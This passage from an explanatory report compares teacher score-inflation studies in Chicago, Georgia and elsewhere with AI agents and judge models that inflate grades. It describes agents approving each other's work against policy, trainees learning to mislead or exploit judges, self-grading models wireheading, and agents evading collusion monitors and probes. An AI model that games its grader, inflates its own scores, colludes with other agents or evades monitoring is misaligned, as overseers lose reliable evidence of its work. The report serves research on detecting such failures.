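In another version of the game, the agents could send each other complete logs. After receiving a log, trained agents accepted the work about as often as untrained ones (92% of the time), so they had not simply learned to reject. But even by a lenient check that ignored formatting, they accepted work without the complete log in 21% of verdicts, down from 35%. The 1% figure comes from a game in which rejecting is always correct, and it overstates how reliably the agents check work when checking is possible.

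All these results come from one model and one kind of game. PROVE also needs evidence that a program can verify, so a developer could apply it to a rule that code must pass certain tests before approval, but not to a rule that an argument must be convincing.

### Is it really collusion?

One could defend the untrained agents. The partner's work is right 87% of the time, the log can never arrive, and nearly every refusal receives critical feedback. A new employee in that position might reasonably conclude that the rule was out of date and that the boss wanted accurate verdicts.

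However, the instructions give little support to this reading. Under them, the agents must maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", and must reject work if the evidence falls short. The agents can always comply by rejecting. A reviewer who accepts everything doesn't tell the principal which 13% of the work is bad, so a principal who is satisfied with an 87% success rate could save money by having no review. Over both versions of the game, untrained agents rejected only 25% of defective work, compared with 70% for trained ones.

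The objection is still fair about the design, because the developer wrote a rule and then rewarded agents for breaking it. It also raises doubts about the word "collusion", since these agents, unlike firms that fix prices, don't need each other's cooperation. Accepting earns an agent reward whatever its partner does. When an untrained agent played with a trained one that nearly always rejected its work, it still accepted without the log in 69.0% of verdicts, about as often as with an untrained partner (72.5%), so its leniency was not a returned favour. The two agents do collude in the broad sense used here, since both keep up verdicts that the rules don't support, and *Sticky Collusion* found that the habit can outlast both the incentive and the original partner.

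### When a judge's score becomes the reward

Mutual checking can go wrong even when the agents' weights stay fixed, because the agents remember past feedback. When developers use a judge model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the weights of the model being trained (the trainee) change too, and the judge then scores the updated trainee's answers. Developers use this method for medical advice, essays and other work that a simple program can't mark.

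A trainee's average score can rise because its answers improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. Suppose the trainee writes a good answer 40% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, and the judge gives good answers 1 and bad answers 0.2. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. It rises to 0.72 if the trainee writes good answers 65% of the time, or if it writes as many bad answers as before but the judge gives them 0.53.

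If the judge's weights are fixed, the trainee's bad answers can score higher only by changing to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If training also changes the judge, it can become more lenient and score the same bad answers higher. The judge and trainee then drift together without either having to exploit the other.

Self-rewarding training, in which one model is both grader and graded, dates from 2024. In the original method, a model scored its own answers and was then trained on pairs of the best and worst, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). A later version also trained the model's judging. These methods can produce answers that an outside judge rates as better. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to compare models' answers with those of a baseline model. The self-rewarding model won 19.7% of the comparisons, while a model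 trained only on high-scoring answers won 7.3%.

The training score cannot show such gains on its own, because it should rise whether or not the work improves. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls it uninformative for this reason. When two judges from other model families scored the answers, the gain was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

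### Training against a fixed judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the training judge's scores alongside those of a stronger reference model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers taught small judges to imitate the reference model's 0-to-9 scores, and then used the judges' scores to train three other models. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the reference model fell, and using larger judges only delayed this.

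Liu and colleagues found that one model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what users asked. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected did this. The problem had seemed solved because the reference model also gave higher scores to models trained this way. The trainee that misled judges also scored 89.6% in creative writing on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of several much stronger models. Neither the reference model nor GPT-4.1 stood to gain from high scores, but the same tricks worked on both.

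Agreement with the reference model also did not show which judges would remain reliable during training. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference model slightly more (87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) than a reasoning judge with 4 billion (85.9), yet the reference model gave lower scores to the models trained with the larger judge. A test on existing answers cannot cover the unusual answers that a model will discover during training.

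Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a trainee's exploitation of its judge grows during training. The judges were models that marked medical and scientific answers against a checklist. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the trainee's newly credited checklist items a panel of three models from different companies unanimously rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the rejected share of new credit for medical answers rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the trainee with the weaker judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the trainee with the more accurate judge kept improving.

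Even with the better judge, training did not guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when it judged overall quality. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. The answers did meet more of the stated standard, so this is not score inflation in the strict sense. But as in the Kenyan schools, the gains were largely limited to what the formula rewarded.

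*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, argues that training tolerates a judge's mistakes. However, it did not test specifically for exploitation, and in its legal and financial tasks, answers grew until 35% to 96% of them hit the length limit. This happened with every judge, so the cause may be the general set-up rather than any one judge's errors.

Both views can be right, depending on the kind of error. A judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that leniency is a consistent error, which training can exploit. In one of its examples, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that a human rated 2.

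A high score can also hide a failure unrelated to exploitation. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a replay of an earlier experiment with two trained models, one trained on a judge's scores and the other on the results of running its code. Both produced many programs that weren't valid code but still got high scores from judges. Missing records made it impossible to find the cause, but a quick syntax check would have exposed the problem.

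### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to give a grader a stake is to let it choose its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models do a task and then grade themselves. In one version, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an external measure of quality determined the reward.

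When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave its summaries about 0.95 out of 1, while their score on the external measure stayed near 0.05. A model trained on the external measure, without grading itself, scored about 0.20 on that measure. The gap between the grade and the external score is partly an artefact, because the external measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary rarely scores close to 1. Comparing the gap across versions is more reliable. The gap was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so overconfidence explains much of it and the reward explains most of the rest.

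Inflation was also much lower, at about 0.20, when the task was to decide whether a film review was positive. This fits the Wellesley study's suggestion that lenient marks are easier to give where errors are harder to prove.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model judged whether its own answers to school mathematics problems were correct, then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou trained the model on the correct solutions instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's approval did not inflate.

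Zhou also had the original, unchanged judge mark the new answers. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before training. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more wrong answers than before. The wrong answers had become more convincing, so a more lenient judge can't explain all of the inflation. At least part of it was exploitation, even though the grader and trainee were the same model.

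Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and got most problems right, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. Inflation appeared in three of five runs with a Gemma model.

The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own solution before using the trainee's answer, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recalculate. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. A small judge that was bad at programming became less reliable when it had to commit to its own solution first.

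Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, provide better evidence of joint drift. They trained one of Cohere's small models to follow instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. During training, a judge model decided whether each requirement had been met. The table shows the trained model's score on a test that a program graded.

| Judge during training | Test score | Training steps |
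|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9% | 0 |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | 73.8% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, fixed | 85.0% | 500 |
| The trainee itself, no safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| The trainee itself, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |

The runs had different lengths, so small differences between them mean little, but the trainee's score fell by almost 19 points when the judge's weights changed along with its own. Using a fixed copy of the trainee as the judge did no harm. Dash and colleagues call the failure "always-yes collapse", because the model can increase its reward by approving everything. Their safeguards included training the judge on examples with known answers and penalising it for approving parts of answers that had failed overall.

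Self-judging does not always lead to collapse. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small model that judged its own answers learned nearly as much as it did with much larger judges. But a developer can't tell from the training score alone whether collapse has occurred.

### Training the judge alongside the trainee

There is good reason to keep training a judge. As a trainee improves, its answers become more alike in quality, and a fixed judge may no longer be able to tell which is better. For this reason, *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that judges should develop along with the models they score.

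*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) did this without letting the judge learn from its own scores. It used one model to set difficult tasks and another to solve them. The judge then learned from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. The solver's answer ranked above the task-setter's, and an answer assembled from smaller steps ranked above one written in a single attempt.

The solver improved through all ten rounds. A version with a fixed judge improved as quickly for about three rounds, then levelled off, ending 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks and 1.7 lower on tasks with checkable answers. The second result is more useful because a lenient judge could not have inflated it. But in the first round, an outside model preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time, so most of the judge's training examples from that round taught it the wrong preference.

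Joint training can also fail without inflating any scores. *V_1* (2026) trained a model to write programs and to predict whether they would pass tests. The paper warns that the model may begin to write empty programs, because it can earn a high reward for correctly predicting that they will fail.

### How far the comparison with schools goes

A model that grades itself for a reward has more to gain than any teacher in the school studies. In the inequality from the first part of this report, its share of the benefit, a, is 1, and the chance of getting caught, q, is zero unless somebody checks. Without checks, only h, its resistance to giving a false score, limits inflation, and the training can weaken h. New York's teachers gained almost nothing from each extra point and mostly stopped raising scores at the pass mark. Africa and Ting's model had no stopping point like this, and its scores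 rose almost to the top of the scale.

Schools and AI training also both offer examples of two sides sharing an interest in improvement without either controlling the measure. The Mexican schools that paid both students and teachers had the largest gains in learning, and outsiders ran their tests. Chu and colleagues likewise trained judge and solver together without letting the judge supply its own training examples.

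The comparison with schools fails when grader and trainee share weights. Changing how a model writes can also change how it judges, whereas a teacher does not become more lenient because a student has learned something. Training a model to judge can also affect its other work. Luo and colleagues' agents became worse at their own tasks after training that rewarded only reviewing.

Models also get far more practice than students at pleasing a grader. A student might sit an important exam a few times a year, whereas Zhou's model wrote about 1,000 answers over two rounds of training. That training raised its approval rate by 22 percentage points without improving its mathematics.

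## Finding inflation in the pattern of scores and answers

A principal who did not watch the grading can still look for signs of inflation in the results. One sign is a jump in the number of scores at the pass mark, but it doesn't reveal a grader who raises scores elsewhere on the scale. Multiple-choice tests provide more evidence, because anyone raising a score has to change particular answers.

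*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used such a record to estimate how often teachers or administrators cheated in Chicago's public schools. It drew on more than 700,000 sets of answers from students in grades 3 to 7 who took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000. After each test, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which also gave them an opportunity to change answers.

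### Four signs of a doctored answer sheet

The method first uses a statistical model (a multinomial logit) to estimate each student's chances of choosing A, B, C or D on every question from the choices of students with similar backgrounds and similar scores in earlier and later years. Including later scores helps protect good teachers from false suspicion. Students who really learned something should still know some of it a year later, so the model predicts that they will do well.

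Jacob and Levitt then calculated four indicators for each class, starting with the least likely block of identical answers. For each run of consecutive questions, they multiplied the probabilities of a student's answers, then multiplied the results for all classmates who gave the same answers. Suppose ten students give the same five answers. If each answer had a 90% chance, the probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each had a 30% chance, it is 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. A weak class that agrees on the hardest questions therefore stands out far more than ten strong students who all get the easy questions right. The calculation wrongly treats answers as independent, but this matters little when the result is used only to rank classes.

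Another indicator measures how much the class agrees over the whole test. For each question, it sums the squared differences between the number of students who chose each option and the number the model predicted, then divides by the class size. If the model predicts that 5 students out of 20 will choose B and 15 do, that option adds 10², or 100, to the sum. The indicator is the average of these results over all questions.

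Students may also give the same answers because of how their teacher taught them, so a third indicator measures how much the agreement varies between questions. A teacher who changes only some answers will produce extreme agreement on those questions and ordinary agreement on the rest. Finally, the method compares students' answers with those of others who got the same total score. Most students with a given score get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so a class that does the opposite looks suspicious.

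Each class gets a rank from 0 to 1 on each indicator, relative to other classes in the same subject, grade and year. The combined measure is

suspicion = r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄².

Squaring gives extra weight to extreme ranks. A class that ranks 0.5 on all four measures gets 1, while a class with two ranks of 1 and two of 0 gets 2, although the average rank is the same. An earlier version of the study, Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2002), gives the ranks of two real classes. The suspected class ranked at about 0.99 on all four measures, for a total of 3.9. More than half of its students gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions. An ordinary class ranked at 0.43, 0.49, 0.32 and 0.17, for a total of 0.56.

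A separate measure looks for scores that rise sharply and then fall back:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

Learning from a good teacher should partly last, but points from altered answers should disappear at the next honest test. The suspected class gained 1.7 grade levels in a year, compared with 0.9 for the average class, and then declined. Only the students with the suspicious answers rose and fell like this, while the few others in the class made normal progress.

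### From suspicious classes to a cheating rate

Honest classes can also have odd answers or a lucky year, and Jacob and Levitt allowed for this when they estimated cheating. In most classes, how suspicious the answers were was only weakly related to how much scores rose and then fell. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, though, large rises and falls became sharply more common. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in the middle of the distribution to estimate how many of these classes would have had such swings without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating.

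In an invented example with 1,000 classes, 5% are high on each measure. If the measures were unrelated, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 classes would be high on both by chance. If 13 classes are high on both, the excess is 10.5, so about 1% of all classes cheated. Each of the 13 has about an 81% chance of having cheated (10.5 ÷ 13), but the calculation doesn't identify which ones did.

In the real data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one subject test, depending on the cut-offs. They estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes had cheating on at least one of the year's four tests, which they summarise as a minimum of 4 to 5%.

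The estimate assumes that, without cheating, the two measures would be as weakly related in the tail as elsewhere. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled students into imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating, so the arithmetic alone does not produce the result. Shuffling can't rule out honest causes that affect a whole class, such as an unusual teacher. However, if a teacher had just spent longer on fractions, the questions with the most agreement would be more likely to test the same skill, and in suspected classes they were no more likely to do so than elsewhere. Later scores also point to cheating. Among the tenth of classes with the largest gains, those with unsuspicious answers kept 81% of their extra gain the next year, while those with the most suspicious answers lost most of theirs. A retest in 2002 gave more direct support.

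### Cheating under pressure

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached the national norm in reading. A school that didn't improve could be closed and its staff dismissed or moved. From 1997, students in certain grades also had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade.

Across all classes, the increase in cheating was small enough to be due to chance. In classes one standard deviation below average, however, cheating rose by about 0.65 percentage points in response to probation and 0.43 in response to the promotion rules, from a base of 1.1%. These figures follow from Jacob and Levitt's regression table, although their text assigns each to the other policy. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. Cheating rose in the weak classes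 even though the city did not close any elementary school under the probation policy in those years and the promotion rules did not directly affect teachers' pay.

Other differences in how often teachers cheated also fit the inequality from the first part of this report. Cheating was about 20% more likely for every 10-point increase in the share of a class whose scores counted in official results. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own students. It was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat. Teachers mostly cheated for students in the second-lowest quarter of the national distribution, the group just below the national norm.

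In New York, by contrast, extra pressure on schools had no visible effect on inflation. One possible reason is that teachers can think of finding another point in an essay as generosity, but know that erasing one answer and filling in another is forgery. If so, h is larger for forgery, and only a larger gain would outweigh it.

### What a careful cheat can hide

Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering real answer sheets. They simulated crude cheating by correcting the same block of consecutive questions for several students, and careful cheating by correcting wrong answers at random. They also simulated a good teacher, whose students improve by the same amount but mostly on easier questions, and keep some of the gain. The table shows how often the strictest cut-offs flagged the altered class.

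| Answers improved | Crude cheat | Careful cheat | Good teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% | About 1% |
| 6, for half of the class | Over 50% | 34% | 2% |
| 9, for the whole class | About 90% | About 90% | Nearly 40% |

The method misses most moderate cheating because scores vary so much from year to year. A class that would have had a bad year may look average after a teacher has corrected some answers. The method is also unfair to the very best teachers, though only about one class in 1,000 gains as much as is assumed in the last row.

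Some kinds of help, such as extra time, leave little trace in the answers. Jacob and Levitt also deliberately left out a common pattern in which nearly every student in a class ended the test with a string of the same letter. Someone had probably filled in the blanks or told students to, but a teacher could defend that as good test technique.

A more basic weakness is that every measure compares classes with other classes. If all of Chicago's teachers had raised their students' scores by the same amount, no class would have changed rank. If they had all corrected their students' answers to the same question, the model would have predicted the right answers. A school where every teacher cheats every year may also escape detection, because its students' scores never fall back.

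### Erasures in Georgia

Erased answers leave faint marks that a scanner can detect, which gives analysts a more direct sign of tampering. Students also erase their own answers, so analysts count changes from wrong to right and look for classes with far too many. In a 2008 mathematics retest in Georgia, fifth-graders in a comparison group averaged 0.75 such changes. According to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive audit report* (2009), the averages in five of the six schools under suspicion ranged from 1.77 to 15.19.

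The office then had the testing company check the whole state's 2009 tests, as its *Statewide Analysis* (2010) describes. The company flagged a class if its average number of changes exceeded

μ + 3σ/√n,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for all students in the state, and n is the size of the class. On one test, students had made 1.73 erasures of any kind on average, with a standard deviation of 2.11. The limit for a class of 20 was therefore 1.73 + 3 × 2.11/√20 ≈ 3.15. Larger classes had a lower limit, because chance affects their averages less.

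If classes were random samples of Georgia's students, about one in 1,000 would exceed the limit, but 40 in 1,000 did. Cheating may not explain the whole difference, because classes aren't random samples. Students will make more corrections if their teacher tells them to check their work. The limit also assumes a normal distribution, which is only approximate for small classes. The company warned that a flag was a reason to look for other evidence.

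The concentration of flagged classes in Atlanta was hard to explain without cheating. According to the Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, an erasure analysis flagged more than a fifth of classes in 52 of the city's 90 elementary and middle schools (58%), compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state (3%). The investigators first checked the analysis at the testing company, then conducted over 2,100 interviews. Staff in 30 schools confessed. The investigators did not establish cheating in 12 of the 56 schools they examined, which could mean that those schools were innocent or that the proof was missing.

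The share of flagged classes in Georgia fell from 4% in 2009 to 2% or less in every year from 2010 to 2014, according to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement (2015). The scandal and the state's monitors probably deterred many teachers, but some may have switched to methods that leave no erasures, such as pointing to the right answer during the test. Like the Chicago method, erasure analysis also misses cheating that is equally common in every class. If every teacher in Georgia had corrected two answers per student, the state's average number of erasures per student would have risen by two and no class would have stood out.

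### Neighbours with the same wrong answers

Students can also inflate scores without a grader's help. In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2015) studied a science course of 242 students at a leading American university after a student reported cheating during a multiple-choice midterm. Like the analysts of the Mexican tests, they compared the number of answers each pair of students had in common to the number expected from the students' ability.

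Matching wrong answers were better evidence than matching right answers. Students who had sat next to each other shared about 3.4 wrong answers, compared with 2.3 for an average pair. They also shared about one extra right answer, but an average pair shared 31. If two students each have an 80% chance of getting a question right, and its three wrong options are equally tempting, they will both be right 64% of the time but choose the same wrong option only about 1% of the time. An extra shared wrong answer is therefore much more surprising than an extra shared right answer.

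Pairs of neighbours were 62 times as likely as an average pair to be in the most suspicious 0.1% of pairs. Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated.

But students who sit together are often friends who study together, and they may have learned the same mistakes. To test this, Levitt and Lin let students choose their seats for the final exam, recorded the choices, and then moved everyone to random seats. Students who had chosen to sit together did not share unusually many wrong answers once they were apart, so studying together could not explain the midterm results.

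Almost all signs of cheating disappeared in the final exam. The course had also used four supervisors instead of one and two versions of the paper, so the experiment doesn't show which measure reduced cheating the most. After the midterm analysis, the professor reported 12 students and four confessed, but the university dropped the case under pressure from parents.

This method can also miss cheating. Someone who copies from an excellent student will mostly share right answers, which are weak evidence of copying, and someone who gets answers by phone may not be sitting near the source.

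### Traces that models leave

Developers can look for similar traces in AI systems and repeat the conditions as often as they like. Identical errors are the most obvious trace. If two models choose the same wrong options far more often than they would by chance, a developer may suspect that one copied the other.

However, two models can make the same errors without having been in contact. Developers train many models on much of the same text, so the models may repeat the same misconceptions. They may also have learned from the answers of the same older model. For a fairer comparison, similar to moving students apart, the developer can have the same two models answer the questions separately, and count only matches beyond the number found that way as evidence of copying. This test is weak for two copies of one model, which may make so many identical errors when separated that contact can add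 few more.

If the judge gives scores on a scale, a jump in the number of scores at the pass mark is another sign of inflation. But a judge may give certain scores often, such as 8, wherever the pass mark is. The developer can check for this by moving the pass mark and seeing whether the jump moves with it.

A score gain that disappears when another judge grades the work resembles the Chicago scores that fell the next year. The model may have learned what raises one judge's scores, but the judges may also just have different standards. A gain that holds up with another judge doesn't prove that the work is better, since Liu and colleagues' trained model also got undeservedly high scores from outside judges.

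For an AI judge, the closest counterpart to an erasure is a recorded change of verdict. If a judge reviews its first verdicts and changes 50 fails to passes but only 2 passes to fails, someone should read those cases. The same pattern could appear without inflation if the first verdicts were too strict.

### Monitors that already know the result

A model can also read the agents' messages and look for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) that the published success rates of such monitors can be misleading. They simulated 2,500 committee discussions, each with three to eight agents running on the same model. After four rounds of public messages, the agents voted between an option that the evidence supported and a worse one. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the worse option.

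Mohsin and Rahman measured the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random case of collusion a higher score than a random honest case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two judge models that read the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. The study counted collusion as successful when all the colluders voted for the worse option, so the votes largely revealed which cases were collusion. A simple rule that flagged any discussion with a vote for that option scored 0.99. The test before the vote also included 588 failed attempts at collusion, so timing may not explain the whole drop.

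In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. A program given only each agent's public position caught 5% of attempts, with a false alarm rate of 1% on honest discussions. The better judge caught 25% at the same false alarm rate, so it must have used other cues. Both judges were fairly small models, and stronger ones might do better.

Monitors that look inside the agents had appeared much more successful. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the best one caught 86% of attempts before the vote. But Mohsin and Rahman also included agents that received the same secret instructions and refused to follow them. A type of probe that Rose and colleagues had published could not tell these agents from colluders. The best probe could, but mostly by reading the instructions and the note saying that the agent had declined. When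 Mohsin and Rahman removed this text, the probe's AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

The probe did no better than chance on records from Shi and colleagues' game, in which agents with no secret instructions come to approve each other's work without seeing it. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans openly.

None of these experiments involved grading. A second task, in which agents voted on whether to accept flawed computer code, came closer, but the reviewers colluded with each other rather than with the code's author. The problem with the test would still apply to grading. If every inflated case in a test has a high score and every honest case a low one, a monitor can succeed just by flagging high scores. A fair test also needs good work that earned its high score and attempts at inflation that failed.

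### Whether a judge sees what people see

Even the label "collusion" depends on someone's reading of a conversation. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents dividing up work such as software tasks. A judge model, GPT-5.4, rated the agents' conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and three people rated 36 of the same conversations for comparison.

The table shows how closely the judge's ranking of the conversations matched the ranking by median human rating. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The last two columns compare the judge and a single person each with the other two people.

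| Question for the raters | Judge and all three people | Judge and two people | One person and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents collude? | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did they try to tamper with others' decisions? | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did they plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate? | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as one person does, since none of the differences was statistically significant. With 36 conversations, however, even a large difference could fail to reach significance, and the gap on the second question is large. They also picked equal numbers of conversations that the judge had scored low, medium and high. Clear differences are easier to rank, so agreement may be lower in ordinary use, where most conversations are probably unremarkable.

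A judge can also match human readers without detecting harm. When Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, the judge's ratings rose by 0.51 points on average across 19 models, but the two agents' advantage over the others did not rise detectably. Agents often planned to collude and then didn't, so a monitor that reads only messages would report inflation that never happened.

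### How many flags are right

The number of false alarms depends on how rare the problem is, as well as on the detector. Suppose 5% of graders inflate scores, roughly the rate of cheating in Chicago's classrooms. A monitor catches 25% of them, its recall, and also flags 1% of honest graders, like the better judge in the committee experiment. Among 10,000 graders,

- 500 inflate scores, and the monitor flags 0.25 × 500 = 125 of them;
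- 9,500 are honest, and the monitor flags 0.01 × 9,500 = 95 of them.

Of the 220 flags, 125 are correct, or about 57%. The monitor misses the other 375 graders who inflate scores. If only 1% of graders inflated scores, about 20% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

Reducing false alarms makes flags more reliable than catching more cases does. If the monitor caught 50% of cases instead of 25%, 72% of its flags would be right. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of honest graders, 93% would be right. Combining two unrelated signs, as in Chicago, helps because it reduces false alarms. If each sign flags 5% of honest cases, only 0.25% will show both by chance, although the combination also misses more of the guilty.

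A flag that is right 57% of the time is a good reason to investigate a teacher but not to punish one. Georgia later used much stricter limits, such as a single class at seven standard deviations, but the Governor's Office of Student Achievement still treated a flag only as a reason to investigate.

Even such an unreliable flag can be a useful deterrent for a model in training. If every flag brings a penalty F, inflating a score raises the expected penalty from 0.01F to 0.25F, so honesty is the better choice whenever the gain from inflation is below 0.24F. But training with this penalty also favors inflation that the monitor misses. In the committee experiment, a probe's recall fell from 87% to 55% when agents knew about it and colluders were told to evade it, even though those agents had not been trained against it.

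## Finding inflation by grading the work a second time

Suspicious patterns are rarely enough to tell whether a particular score is too high. An audit score, given by someone with no stake in the result, is a more direct check. In 2002, Chicago's school authority used suspicious answer patterns to choose which classes would take a second test, and the results also showed how reliable those patterns were.

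### The Chicago retest

About 100,000 Chicago students took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills each spring, and the authority retested roughly 100 classes a year as a check. For a long time it chose most of these classes at random, but later it concentrated on those with the largest gains. It rarely disciplined anyone. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) say they knew of only one disciplinary case in the previous decade.

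In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the authority's chief executive, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose the classes, using the method they had developed on earlier answer sheets. The budget covered at most 120 classes, although they believed about 200 cheated each year. They also could not use one of the method's main signs of cheating, a fall in scores the following year, because the next year's test had not taken place yet.

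The retest came three to four weeks after the original and used a different version of the test. Specially trained staff from the authority's accountability office ran it and guarded the answer sheets closely. They told the students that the result would not affect them.

For each of the five groups of classes, the table shows how much scores had risen since 2001 and how much they then changed on the retest. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

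| Group | Classes | Reading: gain, then change on retest | Mathematics: gain, then change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8, then −16.2 | 30.0, then −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6, then −8.8 | 17.3, then −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2, then −6.8 | Not retested |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6, then +0.5 | 28.8, then −3.3 |
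| Random choice | 24 | 14.5, then −2.3 (both subjects combined) | |

In reading, the classes with suspicious answers and large gains lost more than a year's normal progress. Their remaining gain was 12.6 points, slightly below the city's average of 14.3. The classes with suspicious answers but no unusual gains had really gained only 7.8 points, about half a year's progress. Jacob and Levitt had expected to find such classes, in which a weak teacher cheats to hide how little the students have learned.

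None of the four classes in the tips group had answers suspicious enough to be chosen without a tip. They lost some of their gain on the retest but were still well above average. Four classes are too few to show whether anonymous tips are useful.

In 29 classes, scores fell by more than a year's progress on average across the subjects retested. The authority investigated all 29, looking at erasures and visiting the schools. Jacob and Levitt wrote while the disciplinary cases were still open, but they expected a substantial number of teachers to be punished. In at least two schools, the results suggested that administrators had organised the cheating.

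### Why honest classes had to take the retest

Scores can fall on a retest even if nobody cheated. Students may try less hard when the result doesn't count, and classes with unusually large gains have often been lucky. Suppose a class has really gained 15 points, and lucky guesses and a good day add another 10. The class appears to have gained 25, but it is unlikely to be as lucky again, so its score will probably fall by about 10 points on the retest.

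The random group shows how much scores fall when students try less hard, and the group with large gains but ordinary answers shows the effect of luck as well. Neither effect was large. The clearest comparison between the suspected classes and this second, apparently honest group is in mathematics, where both had gained almost the same amount. The suspected classes lost 10.7 points and the second group lost 3.3, so about 7.4 points of the suspected classes' decline, or half a year's progress, looks like inflation.

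Luck on the first test would explain less than 2 points of the 16.7-point difference in reading decline between the suspected classes and the apparently honest ones. The suspected classes had gained 8 points more, and more of that gain may have been luck that disappeared on the retest. Across all the retested classes, though, 10 extra points of gain went with only about 2 extra points of decline.

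Officials could not have made these comparisons under the earlier practice of retesting only the classes with the largest gains. Gains of 30.0 and 28.8 points in mathematics look the same if gain is the only criterion, so excellent teachers would have come under the same suspicion as cheats. Officials would also have had trouble interpreting a 5-point loss on the retest, because they did not know how much an honest class with a similar gain would lose. The comparison group provided that information, since none of its classes lost more than 7 points in reading, while over 80% of the most suspicious classes did. Selecting by gain would also have missed most of the 21 classes that had suspicious answers but no unusual gains.

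A purely random retest can show that cheating is uncommon, but it would miss most of the people responsible. If 200 of Chicago's nearly 7,000 classes cheated, a random sample of 117 would contain only three or four of them.

The retest had weaknesses. Some principals and parents refused to allow it, and officials limited how many classes could be retested in each school after principals objected. Jacob and Levitt chose suspects partly by the size of their gains, which probably brought in some excellent teachers by mistake. After the retest, the most suspicious classes still had above-average gains in mathematics. Those results also include sections on which nobody suspected cheating, because a class suspected on one of the three mathematics sections had to retake all of them.

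The retest also tested how well the signs of cheating predicted a drop in scores. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than other retested classes. Being in the top 1% for identical blocks of answers predicted an extra loss of only about 3 points. Jacob and Levitt had given all their signs equal weight, and concluded that they should give more to the pattern of hard and easy questions. They were cautious because most of the retested classes were suspects, and the best weights for ordinary classes might be different.

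### Comparing results with a test that doesn't count

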